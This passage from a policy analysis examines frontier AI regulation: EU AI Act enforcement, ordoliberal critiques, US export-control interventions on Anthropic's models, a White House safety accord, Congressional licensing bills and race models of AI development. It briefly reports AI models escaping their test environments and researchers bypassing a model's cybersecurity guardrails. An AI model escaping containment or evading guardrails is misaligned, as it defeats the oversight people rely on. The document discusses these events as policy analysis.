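As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

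The legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because both accidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a better argument in its July 2025 guidelines, under which the duty to manage systemic risk begins when a model's main training starts. On that reading, a lab that puts a model on the European market must also have managed the risks of testing it. If the labs win the dispute, the Act will be weakest where Amodei sees the greatest danger, in models that labs use internally to build their successors.

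The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. At its current size, the office can investigate two labs, but would struggle to evaluate every new model before its developer replaced it.

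### Wörsdörfer's ordoliberal assessment

Manuel Wörsdörfer, who compared Brandeis with Eucken, has also judged the Act by ordoliberal standards. *The E.U.'s artificial intelligence act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) examines the drafts of 2021 to 2023, before legislators settled the rules on systemic risk. He welcomed the Act's binding force after years of voluntary ethics guidelines, its reach beyond Europe, its rules against discrimination and its public database of AI systems. He also saw in it the ordoliberal aim that the economy should serve society.

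He criticized the drafts for putting business and innovation ahead of human rights, defining AI poorly, leaving many systems almost unregulated and failing to deal adequately with generative AI. He was also concerned about enforcement and about the private bodies that write the technical standards, because affected citizens have little say in the standards and the European Parliament cannot veto them. His complaint about these bodies closely resembles Böhm's objection to industry associations that wrote their own law.

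Wörsdörfer's proposed reforms include independent checks of AI systems before they reach the market, wider public participation in standards and stricter limits on biometric surveillance. He also discusses reversing the burden of proof, so that providers would have to show their systems cause no harm. In a companion paper, *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (2023), he called for a "fundamental overhaul" of the draft and for combining AI regulation with competition policy, since rules on products do little about the power of the companies that sell them.

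The final Act meets some of his demands. It covers the models behind generative AI, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate them, but providers still do most of the assessment themselves. A human-rights lawyer could make many of his other demands, such as those on privacy and surveillance, without relying on ordoliberal theory. His stronger ordoliberal argument comes from two principles he takes from Eucken, correcting harm to outsiders and holding those who cause it liable. The Act addresses the first, but in 2025 the Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

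### Ordoliberal roots or product safety

A rival account treats the Act as an extension of EU product-safety law, and most of the Act's text supports this. The Act's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the internal market. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment and a CE mark, as toys and lifts do, and companies can show compliance by following harmonised standards. The recitals refer to health, safety and fundamental rights far more than to economic power.

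The drafting history also supports reading the Act as product law, but only as it was first proposed. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and settled on the threshold of 10^25 operations in the final negotiations of December 2023. A model trained with more than that needs no CE mark, and the Commission supervises it directly, without the national authorities and testing bodies that product law relies on.

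Some of these additions closely follow the Digital Markets Act, which Massarotto traces to ordoliberalism. That law presumes that a platform is a gatekeeper if it meets certain thresholds, including 10,000 business users, but lets the company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it does not qualify. The AI Act uses the same two phrases for a provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk, and it also treats 10,000 business users as a sign of reach. The drafters evidently borrowed from a law against private power, but for a different purpose, since a lab with no market power can cross the compute threshold.

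The politics of 2023 are evidence against a simple ordoliberal origin for the Act's rules on the largest models. In November that year, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Eucken had little faith in industries that governed themselves. France and Germany also had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

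The Act most plausibly began as product-safety law and acquired a chapter modelled partly on digital competition rules. That chapter sets general rules but also lets the Commission designate individual models and negotiate commitments with individual labs, a kind of case-by-case discretion that ordoliberals distrust. Wörsdörfer warns in a companion paper that such ad hoc decisions create opportunities for lobbying.

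### Who bears the cost

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, and developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace there would be more than 60 by the end of 2026. If each developer had four or five, about 12 to 16 companies would have models above the threshold. Some of them, especially Chinese developers, may not offer their models in the EU.

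More models will exceed the threshold unless the Commission raises it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. Cheaper chips will let companies far behind the leaders train models above the threshold, a problem foreseen in recital 111.

There appears to be no official estimate of what these duties cost a model developer. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth €170,000 at about €6,000 to €7,000, but that is a poor guide to the cost for a frontier model. If a developer needed 25 specialists, each costing €200,000 a year, the total would be €5 million a year.

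| Developer (invented figures) | Yearly spending on models | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Startup just above the threshold | €25 million | 20% |
| Medium-sized developer | €250 million | 2% |
| Leading lab | €10 billion | 0.05% |

The actual cost would vary with the number and capability of the models, so the table probably overstates the startup's burden. Under Recital 109, small companies should also have simplified ways to comply. But testing and security have fixed costs, which will be most burdensome for a company that has just crossed the threshold.

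Companies below the threshold are much better off than if the same duties applied to everyone. Startups that adapt a lab's model also have some protection, because under the July 2025 guidelines they normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Any discouragement would mostly affect developers close to the threshold. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations would lose little capability and avoid the extra duties, but later training of the same model counts towards the total, so it could not keep improving the model this way indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

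There is no good evidence yet that companies are doing this. Mistral, the European developer with the most obvious reason to complain, signed the code. California's SB 53 addresses the problem with a revenue threshold instead, which spares a startup until it has customers but also spares a well-funded company that trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. A higher compute threshold, combined with the Commission's power to designate smaller models, would protect newcomers without that gap.

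### The AI Act and the three schools

The Act comes closest to the ordoliberal view that the state should set one safety rule for all labs without closing the market. Labs must give notice but do not need permission, the heaviest duties apply only to the largest models, and a public authority enforces them. A neo-Brandeisian would welcome public control over the labs but want measures against their size, while a Chicago economist would worry about the startup in the first row of the table. Product-safety tradition explains most of the Act without any of these schools, and industrial policy may explain its recent history, since the 2026 law gave relief to Europe's manufacturers but kept the duties that fall mainly on American labs. If several European developers cross the threshold, the Commission's decision to raise or keep it will be a better test of whether the same rule applies to everyone.

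## US government approval of new models and the number of developers

Under the EU's AI Act, a lab has to notify the Commission of a very large model but does not need permission to release it. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Yet in June and July 2026 American officials decided when the public could use two labs' newest models, and by December members of Congress had proposed three laws that would give the government a regular power to make such decisions. A government that approves models may also influence how many companies build them, and researchers disagree about whether having fewer developers would be safer.

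### From a voluntary framework to export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for evaluating the most capable models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ten days later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to withhold its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Fable was a version for general sale that had guardrails. American export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the country, so the ban covered Anthropic's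 own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody.

Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, traces the order to a discovery by Amazon, which is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's cybersecurity guardrails, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House. Kahn thinks the theories of commercial sabotage make little sense, and Amazon had $13 billion invested in Anthropic. Still, other labs have now seen that a call to the White House about a rival's model can lead to an order against it. More than 100 cybersecurity and policy experts signed a letter defending the two models as essential tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Many experts also thought the jailbreak unlocked only capabilities that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had.

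On 26 June, OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department told Anthropic the same day that it would relax the controls on Mythos, and *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports both events. The controls on Fable ended on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the guardrails. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Later that month, Google said that it too had given the government a model before release, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

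Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, concluded in mid-June that the United States had a mandatory licensing regime that it did not want to admit to. The description fits those weeks well. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products. It is less clear how far the regime extends beyond those weeks. The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it would not reveal the contents or say when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use and which officials would decide on releases.

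### The White House accord

The administration then turned to promises. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
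- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of this requires companies to get official permission to release a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

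On 3 December, the companies set their first deadlines, agreeing to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

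The accord matters for competition because its signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and it includes a statement that laws may eventually codify its measures. No startup signed it. If Congress later adopts the standards, the largest companies will have written the rules for everyone else. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead the task force that oversees AI policy. Because an antitrust enforcer is close to these meetings, a federal case over them is unlikely, but a private case is still possible.

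### Three bills and the power each would create

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
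| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Power over release | Officials may stop a dangerous model, but labs need no prior approval | Labs need approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary may block release |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to emergency law. Under the July version, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model even during development (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). That version would also bar the use of any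 other federal power to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. An order like the one in June would have needed evidence that a judge could examine.

The MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is a full licensing law. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Its regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Such a limit would bind every lab by law, so none would need the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The secretary's power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, long enough at the pace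 of 2026 for labs to release several generations of models.

### Does approval reduce the number of developers?

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, in addition to proof that they are safe. The Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half. Critics replied that some of the missing drugs would not have worked and that other countries saw declines too. A fall in new drugs also does not necessarily mean a fall in the number of drug companies.

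Banks are a closer comparison, because a new American bank needs a charter before it can open. New charters fell from more than a hundred a year before the 2008 financial crisis to almost none afterwards. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016) that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without the new rules that many bankers blamed, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

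Approval can also favour followers over pioneers. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to market waited about a third longer for approval than the next one. Regulators learned from the pioneer, and small companies were less likely to go first. In frontier AI the pioneers are the richest companies. If officials published their tests and reused them, those companies might face the longer waits while smaller developers benefited from what regulators had learned. This would be the opposite of the usual complaint about licences, which is that they protect large companies from smaller rivals.

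Delay is the larger danger for a newcomer. If a review takes three months, a leading lab can keep selling its previous model, but a startup waiting to release its first has no revenue. If the startup spends $10 million a month, the wait costs it $30 million before it has a customer. Approval is also harder to design for open models, which anybody can download, because officials cannot recall the copies if they change their minds.

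Smaller companies have generally opposed licences. In 2023 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code, and warned that it would concentrate power. In 2024 founders of more than a hundred startups signed a letter against a California safety bill, although its duties applied only to developers that spent very large sums on a model. Their opposition is therefore weak evidence of how much a rule would burden them, though startups may reasonably fear that legislators will later lower the spending threshold.

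The July version of the FRONTIER Act was written with this fear in mind. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, explains that the lightest duties applied to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Heavier duties also depended on revenue and spending, and about five companies faced the full set. Under such a rule, the cost of chips would prevent far more companies from developing frontier models than the law would. The law would have a greater effect if every model above a compute threshold needed approval and the regulator could not keep up.

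### What a larger number of developers costs

Each developer that trains a similar model pays for much of the same work again, so frontier AI has some features of a natural monopoly. With fewer developers, each can spread that cost over more customers, but competition among more developers lowers prices and lets customers leave a supplier they distrust.

The number of developers also affects how much CAISI can spend on testing each model. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million. If each developer submitted four models a year, CAISI could spend $750,000 per model with five developers and about $190,000 with twenty. Sexton supports a budget of at least $100 million, which would raise these amounts to at least $5 million and $1.25 million. Raising the budget that much would therefore do more for the quality of testing than cutting the number of developers to five on the current budget.

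The risk of accidents also adds up across developers. If each developer had a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 4 per cent with two developers and 10 per cent with five. This calculation assumes that the number of developers does not affect how careful each one is, an assumption that models of AI races drop.

### Racing to the Precipice

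The best-known of these models is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

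The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows any capabilities, not even its own. Extra safety is useful to a team only if it wins, which with *n* equal teams happens one time in *n*. But each unit of extra safety lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing costs it *e* × *s*. The team stops adding safety when the gain equals the loss:

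1/*n* = (*e* × *s*)/μ, so *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*)

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this figure, or zero when the figure exceeds 1. The authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. With complete enmity (*e* = 1), the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
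| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in every case, and the risk is lowest when teams know nothing. The risk falls when there is less enmity or when μ is larger, since a larger μ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions, while five run a 60 per cent risk.

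The most capable team wins in all these cases. Every team cuts precautions enough to keep up, so the race makes the winner's AI more dangerous without changing who wins.

### What drives the result

In the model, adding teams raises the risk mainly because each new team is, on average, as capable as the others, whereas real developers differ in capability. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A team far behind the leaders then adds nothing to the risk, so a licensing rule that shut out small developers would not reduce it, and a close race between two large developers would remain dangerous.

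The other strong assumption is that one team wins everything and only its safety matters. The incidents of 2026 do not seem to fit this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported models that reached beyond their test environments, although no lab had won a race. The race model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. If a regulator made every team keep *s* at 0.9 or above, the risk in the model could not exceed 10 per cent, whether there were two teams or five. This is the best argument for approval that can be drawn from the model, but it requires officials who can measure safety and a law that applies to every serious competitor, including Chinese ones.

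Low enmity can reverse the effect of adding teams. If teams know their own capability and *e* is below about 0.09, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

In later work, the answer depends on how soon a developer could achieve dominance and how much developers differ in their concern for safety. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a race in which developers copy successful strategies. If dominance is close, developers that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation may be needed. If it is far off, some rules can leave society worse off by discouraging useful risks. These results held for two developers and for several. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidising a developer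 much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one only somewhat more concerned often increases it. Officials who want to favour a careful lab would therefore need to know how much more careful it is, and labs have an incentive to exaggerate their caution.

### The case for rivalry

Supporters of competition argue that customers reward safer products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that "Safety is how trust is earned." Some evidence supports the argument. When Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that did not rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and OpenAI accepted different terms, many people dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. However, those customers were reacting to a public dispute over principles, not to a risk of catastrophe. Rivalry also gives companies a reason to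 look for faults in one another's products, and Amazon found one in Fable.

The other argument concerns power. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote in August that frontier AI "is too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). With only two approved developers, a government could put pressure on both, or come to depend on both. Kahn thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google could end up as the only officially approved gatekeepers to frontier models. The race models leave out this danger because their only bad outcomes are an accident and a rival's victory.

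### Three objections to licensing and the labs' reply

Sacks also makes the Chicago school's argument about regulatory capture, accusing Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The adviser Eric Miller developed this argument in a July article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), writing that rules calibrated to Anthropic's scale "are not public protections: They are barriers to entry". Miller also argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent tests. Under the SAFE AI Act, however, the government would do the testing, so a small developer would still face a delay but might not have to pay for the tests.

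Critics of the June interventions came closer to an ordoliberal objection, though few would call it that. Dean Ball, a libertarian who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, complained that AI now needs a licence but "the requirements change constantly and are always a secret". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress accepted that some action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but pointed out that a president with secret criteria could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. A published test that applied to every lab would answer much of this criticism, though Eucken would still have worried if officials used it to decide how many labs the country needed.

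Supporters of public control want the government to have stronger powers. In September, Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action and other groups asked the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Jacobs made a similar point about the SAFE AI Act: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Neither statement addresses the size of the companies. A neo-Brandeisian would add public funding for tests and lighter duties for small developers, so that licensing did not give the leading companies an advantage. Sexton, of the centrist think tank Third Way, similarly wants vetting to be "pro-competitive"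 and warns that auditors paid by the labs could become rubber stamps.

Anthropic has responded to its critics by saying that it wants a different kind of regulation. After the June order, it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He favoured rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks.

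The labs' own proposals complicate both the accusation and the reply. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require evaluation before release but not let the evaluator block a model, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. If so, the companies were trying to limit the government's power over them. That is also a form of capture, but not the one Sacks and Miller describe, because a weak law would do little to keep startups out.

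### Approval and the three schools

The June interventions best support the ordoliberal expectation that case-by-case discretion invites unequal treatment and lobbying. Officials acted against Anthropic but left a comparable OpenAI model alone. Anthropic, which had already hired a lobbying firm known for its access to Trump's circle, sent one of its founders to negotiate. The Chicago fear that approval would protect the leading companies remains untested, because only the largest are known to have gone through the process. The bills come closest to the public control that neo-Brandeisians want, but none is law. National security explains the interventions at least as well as any theory of competition, since Mythos could help hackers and another administration might have restricted it too. Party politics may also have played a part. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "leftwing nut jobs", while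 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to a political committee that supports Trump. But the government also delayed an OpenAI model, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.
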